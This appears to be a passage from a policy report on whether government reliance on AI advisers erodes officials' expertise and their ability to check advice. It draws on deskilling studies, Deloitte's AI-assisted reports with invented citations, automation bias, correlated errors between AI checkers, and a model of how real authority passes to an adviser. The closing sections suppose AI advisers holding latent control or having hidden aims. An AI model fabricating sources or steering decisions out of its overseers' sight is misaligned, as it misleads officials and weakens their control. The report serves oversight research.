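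Losing the ability to do a task may not matter if AI does it well enough. Most people no longer navigate by the stars, for example, and few think that loss was worth preventing. Yao thinks the serious loss is the ability to explain or challenge the task. He imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once somebody has set the goal. People would still have to choose the goal, explain to those affected why the result should count, and change course if it turned out badly.

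The distinction helps, but it doesn't settle how much unaided work officials need. An official who has never built a costing might be able to explain why the care voucher would hurt people in remote villages, but she would probably be worse at noticing that a costing had left out residential care. Yao's argument is philosophical, so it can't establish how often officials have the first ability without the second.

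### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of skill loss among experienced staff comes from medicine. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

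*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The margin of error on this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused this fall, though a fall this large within three months would be alarming if it did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published criticisms. The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, and the patients examined without AI before and after its introduction differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas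 per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is the closest of these studies to a replication, and it found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

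| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three found them less often.

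The trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, so they might have improved without AI, which could hide some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

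The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade after AI is removed. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept that habit when working without AI, they would have been paying less attention rather than losing ability.

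A temporary effect could still matter to a government. Officials who use AI every day but sometimes have to judge a proposal without it are like the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones. Still, the Norwegian result is moderately good news about Ruth, because it suggests experienced staff can put the tool aside and work about as well as before.

There is also some evidence that AI can help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

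Pilots may be a better comparison for analysts than doctors looking for polyps. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the research, cockpit automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their understanding of what is happening, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next. Policy analysis is more like those tasks than like spotting a growth on a screen. If the same pattern holds for analysts, Ruth would still remember how to run her forecasting model but might be slower to notice that a forecast had gone wrong and to work out why.

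### Programmers, students and calculators

Research on learners fits the second route better. According to Caosun and Aral, Shen and Tamkin's (2026) study of skill development among programmers using AI found that delegating the work caused the loss of skill, while staying mentally engaged partly prevented it. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, describe a similar pattern across studies of programmers and students. People who handed over whole tasks lost conceptual understanding, but some other ways of using AI preserved learning.

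An experiment with students shows how much the design of the tool matters. According to Catrinescu, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise with an unrestricted AI system, with a restricted version of it, or without AI. The unrestricted version raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. The restricted version, which withheld solutions and prompted students to work things out, raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged.

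The students who used the unrestricted version scored better in practice but learned less. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were a success, and a director who saw only Daniel's papers could make the same mistake. The restricted version did no harm, even though it used the same model. The experiment lasted one course and involved teenagers, who may try less hard to learn than an official whose career depends on the subject.

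The strongest contrary evidence comes from calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills, although people had once expected them to ruin children's arithmetic. There is far less evidence about AI and professional skill. The calculator findings are a reason to be cautious about assuming that people lose the ability to do whatever a machine does for them.

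There is fairly good reason to think AI might differ from calculators. A calculator's user still has to work out which sum the problem needs. In the care voucher case, a calculator could have shown what the saving would be if 4% of recipients moved into residential care, but somebody would first have had to think of residential care. An AI adviser can suggest that possibility, set up the sum and write the paragraph explaining the result. Margondai and colleagues make the same general point, but describe it as a hypothesis with early and limited support. They also mention evidence that habitual users of satellite navigation show a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, so calculators may not be typical even of older tools.

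A tool's effect on learning also depends on where people use it. The calculator studies took place in classrooms, where a teacher's job is to make sure that pupils learn, whereas a junior analyst's main job is to finish the briefing on time. If calculators were harmless partly because of the teachers, a government could get a similar result from AI only if somebody in the department had the time and duty to teach.

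### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

The experiment closest to policy work is by Kewenig and colleagues, who asked 297 office workers to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, half of them used a version that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft, while the other half used an ordinary chat window. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

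The people who had to plan wrote better briefs, even after the planning questions stopped. Three days later, they seemed to remember more about the topics. But they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding than the others did. If departments choose the tool that staff prefer in satisfaction surveys, they may well choose the one they learn less from.

Nobody in the experiment wrote a brief without AI, so it can't show whether the planners learned as much as they would have unaided. It shows only that one way of using AI was better than another over three days. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant to governments, though their finding that users disliked the better version is unlikely to help sales.

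Kewenig and colleagues also cite a study in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort while practising, yet in later tests without AI they wrote better letters than people who had received feedback from human editors. This is direct evidence that people can learn by practising with AI. But a cover letter is short and has a familiar form, so one good example shows much of what there is to learn. An official would learn less about costing a flood defence from seeing a good costing of a care voucher.

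In another experiment they cite, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting AI did no better at first but improved the most on a later task without it. In the invented unit, a similar rule might raise what juniors learn from AI-assisted work from nothing to half, which would more than double the number of seniors in the long run. It would also slow down every paper, and a manager with a three-year horizon would face those delays while her successors got most of the benefit.

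### Policy analysts

The participants in these studies were doctors, programmers, students, pilots and people writing short briefs for an experiment, not policy analysts. The British evaluations of Copilot involved officials, but they didn't test how well those officials worked without it.

A policy analyst who misjudges a training scheme may not find out for years, and may have changed jobs by then, whereas a doctor can get a laboratory result and a programmer's code may crash within seconds. Analysts could therefore have less skill to lose from using AI than is assumed in the models, because years of unaided work taught them less about which policies succeed than they think. But practice also teaches them things they can learn without waiting for results, such as what a costing has to include and where the data are unreliable, and a department needs those skills to judge advice from outside.

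A government could directly measure how using AI affects its analysts' skill. Caosun and Aral propose randomly varying how much staff use AI and testing their independent performance at the start and every six months. A department with 200 analysts and 100 AI licences could allocate the licences by lottery, then ask everyone to estimate the cost of a small scheme without AI twice a year. It would need to report results for new recruits and experienced staff separately, because an average could easily hide a large loss of skill in one group if the other showed no change.

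## Whether officials can recognise bad advice

Officials who have lost some of their skill may still catch many errors, because only some parts of checking advice need expertise. Someone has to notice that something may be wrong, find the error, and be willing to act on it. Suppose a town hall receives a forecast that a new bus route will carry 9,000 passengers a day. An official might notice that this seems high for a town of 11,000 people, and find that the adviser has labelled a weekly figure as a daily one. She might then say nothing because the mayor is due to announce the route the next day.

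Officials usually need subject knowledge to notice that a figure looks wrong, because they need a rough idea of what it should be. Once they have noticed, a patient person without that knowledge can often find the error by looking up a source or rerunning a calculation. Routine checks can also replace some of the noticing, because an official who looks up every source in a paper doesn't have to suspect any of them first. Whether officials act on an error they have found depends less on knowledge than on how much time is left and what happens to people who delay an announcement.

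AI makes bad advice harder to recognise in one respect. A junior consultant may hesitate when a minister asks about the weakest figure in his paper. But *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models present fabricated facts in the same fluent and often confident prose as true ones. It mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases, unaware that a language model had invented them.

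### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a computer system that automatically penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, for A$440,000, to check whether the system worked as intended and whether its code matched the law. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The report found "system defects" and a lack of traceability between the penalties and the legislation behind them, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*.

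On 22 August, seven weeks after delivery, a journalist told the department that some of Deloitte's sources didn't exist. The journalist's questions appear in emails that DEWR (2025) later released. Deloitte had cited a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford on five pages, but she confirmed that there was no such book. Deloitte had also cited an article by the academic Terry Carney under the wrong title, using it to support a principle of software design when it was about attaching conditions to welfare.

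The journalist wrote again five days later about a court case on welfare debts, according to further emails released by DEWR (2025). Deloitte had misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. This was more serious than a missing book, because the department had hired Deloitte partly to find out whether it was obeying the law.

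Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the media. He found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The first was the Crawford book, which he recognised as either invented or "the world's best kept secret" because he had never heard of it and the title sounded preposterous. He noticed the error before looking anything up because he knew who had written what in his field.

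Deloitte explained the errors in a letter published by the Department of Finance (2025). DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use an AI tool to help analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte's chief executive later apologised to the department and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but Deloitte (2025) did not say publicly which ones.

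DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, or 22% of the fee, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian Greens, who wanted a harsher response. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the finance department was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier.

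### What the department's own checks missed

A DEWR official had come close to noticing the problem before Deloitte finished. On 1 July she sent the firm a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the draft. Three were footnote links that led to a "page not found" error, and six were web addresses broken by a stray space. A dead link may be a formatting problem, but it can also mean that the page never existed, and the released emails contain no sign that anyone at the department looked into that. She asked Deloitte to fix the links, and the firm delivered the final report three days later.

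This was a failure to follow up, and it is weak evidence about the department's expertise. An official doesn't need to know any welfare law to search a library catalogue for a book. After the journalist's first questions, somebody checked the references one by one, which a junior official could have done in early July. The emails include a table that marks each reference as "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find".

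DEWR may also have had less reason to check the citations because it didn't know how Deloitte had prepared them. It knew about the AI tool for analysing code, but its deputy secretary wrote in September that nobody had told the department that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had told the finance department the opposite.

The DEWR case gives only weak support to the claim that lost skill leads to weak checking. The department presumably employed lawyers who could have recognised a false account of the court case if they had read that page. Stronger support would require evidence that officials read the page and couldn't tell the account was false.

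It is also hard to say how bad the advice was. Deloitte corrected the references, left its recommendations unchanged, and said that the errors didn't affect its findings. Rudge was sceptical. Deloitte had replaced some single invented references with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. But many of the footnotes cite interviews and internal documents, so the findings may not have depended much on academic literature. DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the corrected version needed further corrections in February 2026.

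Rudge could check a book title from his office, but neither he nor any other outsider could rerun the analysis of the code without access to the system. For this reason, public scandals about AI-assisted advice will tend to involve invented references, even if mistakes in the underlying analysis are just as common and do more harm.

### Errors that anyone can find

Deloitte had a similar problem in Western Australia, where the state government paid it A$166,000 to study a merger of three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays a Guardian investigation, gives two examples of wrong totals. In one, costs of A$514 million and A$145 million are added up to A$399 million instead of A$659 million. In the other, A$396 million and A$116 million are added up to A$823 million instead of A$512 million. Deloitte had used AI to gather and summarise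 research and to proofread, but it isn't clear that AI caused the arithmetic errors.

Anyone with a calculator could have found these errors. The state told reporters that they didn't affect the report's modelling, but in 2026 it suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months and demanded a full refund, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

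The errors in these two reports, and the missing residential care in the earlier example of the care voucher, need quite different checks.

| Error | How to find it | Subject knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| A total that doesn't add up | Rerun the sum | None |
| A book that doesn't exist | Search a library catalogue | None, if someone checks every source |
| An invented quotation from a judge | Read the court order | A little |
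| A real article that doesn't support the claim | Read the article | Some |
| A cost the adviser left out | Ask what else could happen | A great deal |

A department that has lost most of its experts could still catch every problem in the first three rows if it gave someone the time. The loss of expertise would matter for the problems in the last two rows, which would be the only ones left if an adviser corrected all the references and sums.

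### Do officials trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises research on when each is likely. Complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on machines too much, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces their reliance. Officials preparing advice for a minister usually face all three conditions.

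The most relevant experiments found little automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They gave people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and information that cast doubt on it. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

The second experiment found a different bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. People followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. But when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found neither bias. They suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits.

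These results are mildly reassuring about civil servants, but they don't show that officials check advice well. An experiment that compares algorithms with human experts will find no difference if people accept both too easily. The participants also judged short predictions, which are much easier to question than a forty-page paper on pensions.

Selective acceptance may still be the more serious risk for policy advice, even though the civil servants in this experiment didn't show it. Suppose a minister believes that a benefit discourages people from working. Her officials may look hard for mistakes in a paper that disagrees with her and accept one that agrees with little checking. They would catch plenty of errors, but those they missed would mostly favour her view.

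### Saying "I don't know"

An official who can't tell whether advice is right can still protect a minister by admitting it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a children's animation, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and gave only some participants access to its answers.

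In the last experiment, where the AI's answers appeared automatically, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. People in the other experiments also declined less often with AI, even when they had to ask for its answer. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100.

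Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't choose the questions, and somebody whose chatbot is normally right about films has a good reason to believe it. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, answering also makes more sense than declining.

The results are harder to dismiss for the participants who had money at stake. They earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong.

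| Last experiment, with money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 39% | 27% | 34% | Loss of 0.7 cents |
| With AI | 7% | 14% | 79% | Loss of 6.5 cents |

The people with AI would have done much better by declining every question. Having money at stake helped somewhat, since they got twice as many answers right as people with AI who had nothing at stake. In the experiments where people had to request the AI's answer, they requested it less often when they could lose money. This fits the older finding that accountability reduces automation bias.

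The main limitation is that the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that might be reasonable. The participants were also members of the public answering film questions for small sums. Officials have more to lose from a wrong answer, but their ministers may not want to hear that the evidence is unclear.

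### Experts who reject good advice

More expertise doesn't always lead to better use of advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which experts relied on advice too little. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. Professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithms' advice than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

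Wolczynski and colleagues also ran an experiment on personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted less and less of the AI's advice as the experiment went on, even though the advice was always sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI gave advice on only some decisions. Participants rated their own expertise, so some of these "experts" may have been overconfident.

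A pensions specialist in a ministry might behave in the same way. After reading forty AI-written papers in a month, she could start to reject anything that contradicts her, or stop reading closely. She would catch some errors that a new recruit would miss, but also reject some good advice that he would accept. Many tests of how well officials check advice would count only the bad advice they catch, which gives an incomplete picture of the value of their expertise.

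### The case for deferring to a better adviser

If an AI adviser is right more often than the officials who check it, their checking could make decisions worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes and rejects the philosophical version of this argument. According to the argument, when an adviser reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its conclusion and set your own reasons aside, because mixing in your own opinion only makes you less accurate.

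Suppose an AI adviser is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions, an official is right about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of questions. The AI will be right on 28.5% of all questions and the official on 3.5% when they disagree, so the AI is right in about eight out of nine disagreements. An official who overruled the AI whenever she disagreed would raise the error rate from 5% to 30%.

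But she doesn't have to treat every disagreement alike. If the AI recommends closing a rural bus route and she only has a feeling that this is wrong, she should probably give way. If she knows that the local hospital moved last month and the AI used the old address, she should overrule it. Lange's own view allows for this. He thinks people should normally defer to a reliable AI, but should hold back when the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable adviser disagrees, or when the user knows something that the AI probably didn't consider.

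An official needs some expertise to recognise most of these situations. She can see that two advisers disagree even if she knows little about buses, but to realise that the AI has overlooked the hospital's move, she has to know that it moved and why that matters. An official who always deferred might gradually stop learning such things. Lange says one advantage of his approach is that it keeps people engaged, which limits the loss of their expertise.

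The argument for deference also depends on the adviser's track record. An AI that reads scans can have one, because a biopsy later shows whether it was right. Policy advice, as a credence good, rarely gets such a test. A ministry could check some parts against what happened, such as forecasts of how many people will claim a benefit, but it may have no way to check a recommendation about whether to have the benefit at all.

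### A thousand briefings

Weaker checking doesn't necessarily let more mistakes through. Suppose a department produces 1,000 briefings a year. When its own analysts write them, 5% contain a serious error and experienced colleagues catch 80% of the errors, so 10 go uncaught. The department then switches to an AI adviser that makes a serious error in only 1% of briefings, but its officials lose so much skill that they catch only 30% of the errors. The number that go uncaught still falls, from 10 to 7.

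| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with strong checking | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| AI adviser with weak checking | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| AI adviser with no checking | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The department ends up with fewer errors even though its checking has become much worse, and it could stop checking altogether and still do no worse than before. If this example is right, lost expertise does not always lead to bad decisions.

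Advice with fewer errors might still be worse, for example if the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose every remaining error misstates the cost of a policy by £10 million. If the analysts' ten errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they will partly cancel out, typically leaving the department's total wrong by about £32 million (£10 million × √10). If the AI's seven errors all make policies look cheaper than they are, the total will be £70 million too low. Selective acceptance could have the same effect if officials let through the errors that make a popular policy look affordable.

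The same error may also appear in all seven briefings. For example, if each assumed that every family entitled to a benefit would claim it, all seven policies would go wrong. An official who spots the mistake in one briefing can correct it in the others, but nobody is likely to spot it if nobody in the department knows that many families don't claim.

A third difficulty is that the department wouldn't know its own error rate. Officials find three errors a year with the AI adviser, but they would also find three if it made 50 and they caught only 6% of them. A director who sees three errors in 1,000 briefings will probably conclude that the AI is excellent, when it might be no better than the analysts it replaced. To justify relying on the AI for its accuracy, the department therefore needs someone who can measure that accuracy, which takes much of the expertise the department hoped to do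 without.

### Using a second AI as the checker

An obvious solution is to have another AI system check the first one, and for some errors this should work well. A program that searches library catalogues for every reference in a draft would probably have flagged the Crawford book in minutes, and a spreadsheet could have added up the costs of merging two universities. These checks compare the paper with something outside it, so it doesn't matter much whether the two AI systems are similar.

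Overlap between the two systems' mistakes matters more when the second system has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose the first AI makes ten errors in 1,000 briefings and the second catches 80% of ordinary errors. If the systems make mistakes independently, two errors remain. If they share half of their mistakes, and the second system never catches a mistake it would have made itself, it misses all five shared errors and one of the other five. That leaves six errors, three times as many as with independent systems, but still one fewer than the seven that would remain if the department relied on officials who catch 30%.

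There is good evidence that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Buying the checking model from another supplier should therefore help, but less than a department might hope.

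In 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three more advanced models from different companies. The models often got the easier questions right, but all three failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The researchers also planned to use two language models to double-check which of the participants' answers counted as "I don't know", but gave up because both were unreliable. Neither of these small examples was a proper test of AI checking, and newer models may do better.

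A second AI will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound briefings, it will produce about 50 false warnings a year alongside four real ones, and somebody has to work out which four are real. An official with no knowledge of the subject could send every flagged briefing back to the first AI, but if the two systems still disagreed, she would have no way of choosing between them.

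Human checkers are most useful when they catch errors that the AI systems miss. Officials who catch 30% of errors could check the briefings after the second AI. If they are just as good at finding the errors that the two systems share, the six remaining errors fall to about four. If they catch only wrong sums and missing books, which the second AI has already found, all six remain. A department that can afford only a few expert checkers would do better to have them look for what a briefing leaves out and let software check the references.

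## How control can pass from the official to the adviser

A minister who checks advice poorly loses control to her adviser only if she does what he suggests because he suggested it. Economists have a simple model of when this happens and why a sensible official might allow it.

### A model of formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Like Weber, they attribute the gap to differences in what each side knows. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same outcome.

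For example, a roads official has to choose which of ten bridges to strengthen first. The best choice is worth 1 to her. Her adviser also has a favourite, perhaps because it would bring his firm more work. His favourite is worth 1 to her if it is also her best choice, and 0 otherwise. She won't pick a bridge at random, because closing the wrong one during construction would cut off a hospital.

Let *E* be the probability that the official learns which option is best, and *e* the probability that the adviser does. When she knows, she makes her own choice whatever he recommends. When only he knows, her best course is to approve his recommendation without being able to judge it. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability

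(1 − *E*)*e*

even though she signs every decision.

The official also chooses how much to learn. Let *α* be the chance that the adviser's choice also suits her, and let learning cost her *E*²/2, so that each improvement costs more than the last. Her expected benefit, after paying for what she learns, is

*E* + (1 − *E*)*αe* − *E*²/2

Learning the answer herself adds only 1 − *αe* to her benefit on average, because the adviser would have given her the right answer anyway with probability *αe*. She should keep learning until the cost of a little more knowledge equals that gain, which happens at

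*E* = 1 − *αe*

The better the adviser and the closer his wishes are to the official's, the less she should learn. This version simplifies the original model, in which the adviser also chooses how hard to work and the cost of learning can take other forms.

Suppose an adviser knows the best option half the time, and his choice suits the official 90% of the time. She keeps *E* at 0.55, and he has real authority over about 23% of decisions. If she replaces him with an adviser who knows the best option 95% of the time, *E* falls to 0.145 and the adviser's real authority rises to 81%. This isn't a mistake on her part, because her net benefit rises from 0.60 to 0.87 as she gets more right answers and puts less effort into finding them.

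### When the adviser changes

Now suppose *α* falls to 0.5, perhaps because a construction company has bought the consultancy or an AI supplier has released a new version that weighs costs differently. *α* could also fall without any change in the adviser, if an election gave the official different aims.

| | Official's *E* | Adviser's real authority | Decisions he settles that don't suit her | Her net benefit |
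|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adviser (*e* = 0.5, *α* = 0.9) | 0.55 | 23% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Excellent adviser (*e* = 0.95, *α* = 0.9) | 0.145 | 81% | 8% | 0.87 |
| *α* falls to 0.5, expertise stays low | 0.145 | 81% | 41% | 0.54 |
| *α* falls to 0.5, expertise recovers at once | 0.525 | 45% | 23% | 0.61 |

When *α* falls and the official's expertise stays low, the adviser's real authority doesn't change. She approves his recommendations as often as before, so a record of her decisions would look the same, but the share of his recommendations that are unsuitable rises from 8% to 41%. A good adviser makes it rational for her to lose expertise, and the loss harms her only when the adviser changes.

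The loss is fairly small in this example. The official's benefit falls by 0.32, and 0.25 of that comes from having a worse adviser. She would have lost that much even if she could have rebuilt her expertise immediately. Only the remaining 0.07 comes from being unable to rebuild it.

She could protect herself by keeping *E* at 0.55 throughout, but this would leave her 0.08 worse off in every year when the adviser was good and 0.07 better off in every year when he wasn't. It would be worthwhile only if she expected more bad years than good ones. A smaller increase in *E* makes sense even when bad years are much less likely. If she expected one bad year in five and couldn't adjust *E* from year to year, her best *E* would be about 0.22, one and a half times what she would keep if the adviser were always good.

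These calculations assume that she notices when *α* falls. She may not notice if the advice is a credence good, and she would then stay at 0.54 even if she could hire new analysts immediately.

### What the model leaves out

The official in the model learns either everything or nothing. The model leaves out the intelligent customer, an official who couldn't find the best bridge herself but could see that the adviser's choice makes no sense. An official with that kind of partial knowledge would keep more control than the one in the model.

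The model also excludes disasters, because the option the adviser prefers can at worst leave the official no better off. If an unsuitable choice did as much harm as a good choice does good, she would initially keep more expertise (*E* = 0.24). Being unable to rebuild it after *α* fell to 0.5 would then leave her worse off by 0.29 instead of 0.07. The case for keeping expertise therefore depends heavily on how much harm bad advice could do.

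The official's formal authority would also become more useful. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one option would do harm, an official who knows nothing can refuse to approve anything until the adviser shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if she can verify what he shows her.

Treating *e* as fixed probably fits AI better than it fits consultants. In the original model, an official who knows more overrules her adviser more often, so the adviser puts in less effort, and she may gain by staying partly ignorant. An AI system presumably doesn't put less effort into an answer because someone will check it.

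Consultants may also have a reason to keep their clients ignorant. In an extension of the model, the adviser can tell the official something that makes the rest easier for her to learn. He gains from this only if the probability that her preferred option also suits him exceeds *e*, so an adviser who is nearly always well informed will rarely want to teach. This could help explain why consultants so often leave the handover of knowledge until the end of a project, though haste would also explain it. An AI adviser has no contract to protect and will explain its reasoning, accurately or not, for as long as someone keeps asking.

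Finally, *E* can be low because an official is busy. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency as sources of subordinates' real authority, and they mention external examiners who have to accept a thesis because they became involved only when it arrived. An adviser could therefore control decisions even in a department of excellent analysts, if they never have time to look at his work. The department could regain control without rebuilding its skills, by delaying decisions or making fewer of them.

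### A test for latent control

An adviser may have power over an official's decisions without anyone noticing, including the adviser, because the advice has always matched what the official would have wanted. This report calls this latent control. One can detect it by changing the advice while holding the facts fixed and seeing whether the decision changes.

A researcher could test how much control an adviser has over county officials who decide which small libraries to close. The researcher takes 200 past cases, changes the names, and leaves the visitor numbers and costs unchanged. The adviser's paper recommends closure in a random half of the cases and keeping the library open in the rest. If officials close 80% of the libraries when the paper recommends closure and 30% when it doesn't, the recommendation alone determines the outcome in about half of the cases. If the figures are 80% and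 75%, the adviser has almost no control. Someone who looked only at the papers recommending closure would see officials accept 80% of them in both situations.

Officials can reasonably defer to a reliable adviser, because the adviser's recommendation is itself evidence, so a positive result doesn't prove that they are doing anything wrong. Cases where the facts in a paper contradict its recommendation are more revealing. For example, a paper might propose closing a library because hardly anyone uses it, while its own figures show that the library is the busiest in the county. If officials follow the advice even then, the adviser has more control than its reliability can justify.

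None of the inquiries into consultancies ran such a test. A government couldn't ethically give its ministers false advice about real decisions, so it would have to test them on past or invented ones, and people may be less careful when their answers have no consequences.

AI makes it much easier to produce the different versions of advice that the test needs. A department can put the same question and documents to an AI adviser forty times with slightly different wording, whereas few consultancies would agree to write forty versions of a report. If 25 answers recommend closing a library and 15 recommend keeping it, the department has two versions of the advice, based on identical facts, to show to different officials. The same method works for summaries that recommend nothing, such as those the Treasury may have used in the 2025 Spending Review, because researchers can vary what a summary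 leaves out.

### Whose control it is

When a consultant has latent control, it is fairly clear who holds it, because he works for a firm, charges a fee and has his own opinions. An AI adviser may have no preferences. Wuttke and colleagues argue that one can still treat it as an agent, because biased training data, developers' errors in specifying the AI or badly defined objectives can make its output differ from what the government wants. In the model's terms, *α* can be below 1 even if the adviser doesn't prefer one bridge to another.

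Sometimes the AI's developer holds the control. In September 2026, American judges ruling on a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense noted that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent uses it opposes, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic openly says it does this, and a refusal is easy to notice. Policy advice biased by the developer would be much harder to detect. The obvious place to look for it would be advice on subjects where developers have an interest, such as how strictly a government should regulate AI companies.

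In other cases, nobody chose the bias in the advice. If most of a model's training text about health insurance came from the United States, the model might advise a Norwegian ministry to adopt reforms that assume American hospitals and employers. The ministry would lose some control over its health policy without anyone in America gaining it. Nobody would be adjusting the bias to get past the ministry's checks, as a self-interested consultant might, but the ministry would also have nobody to bargain with.

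The test for latent control raises the more practical question of who could change the advice. The developer could retrain the model, and whoever maintains the department's tool could edit its standing instructions. A government with legal power over the developer might be able to order a change. Any of them could turn a bias that serves nobody into one that serves their own interests. This assumes that AI systems have no aims. If some do, they resemble the consultant with a favourite bridge, except that the official wouldn't know what the systems stood to gain.

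### Model bills in American state legislatures

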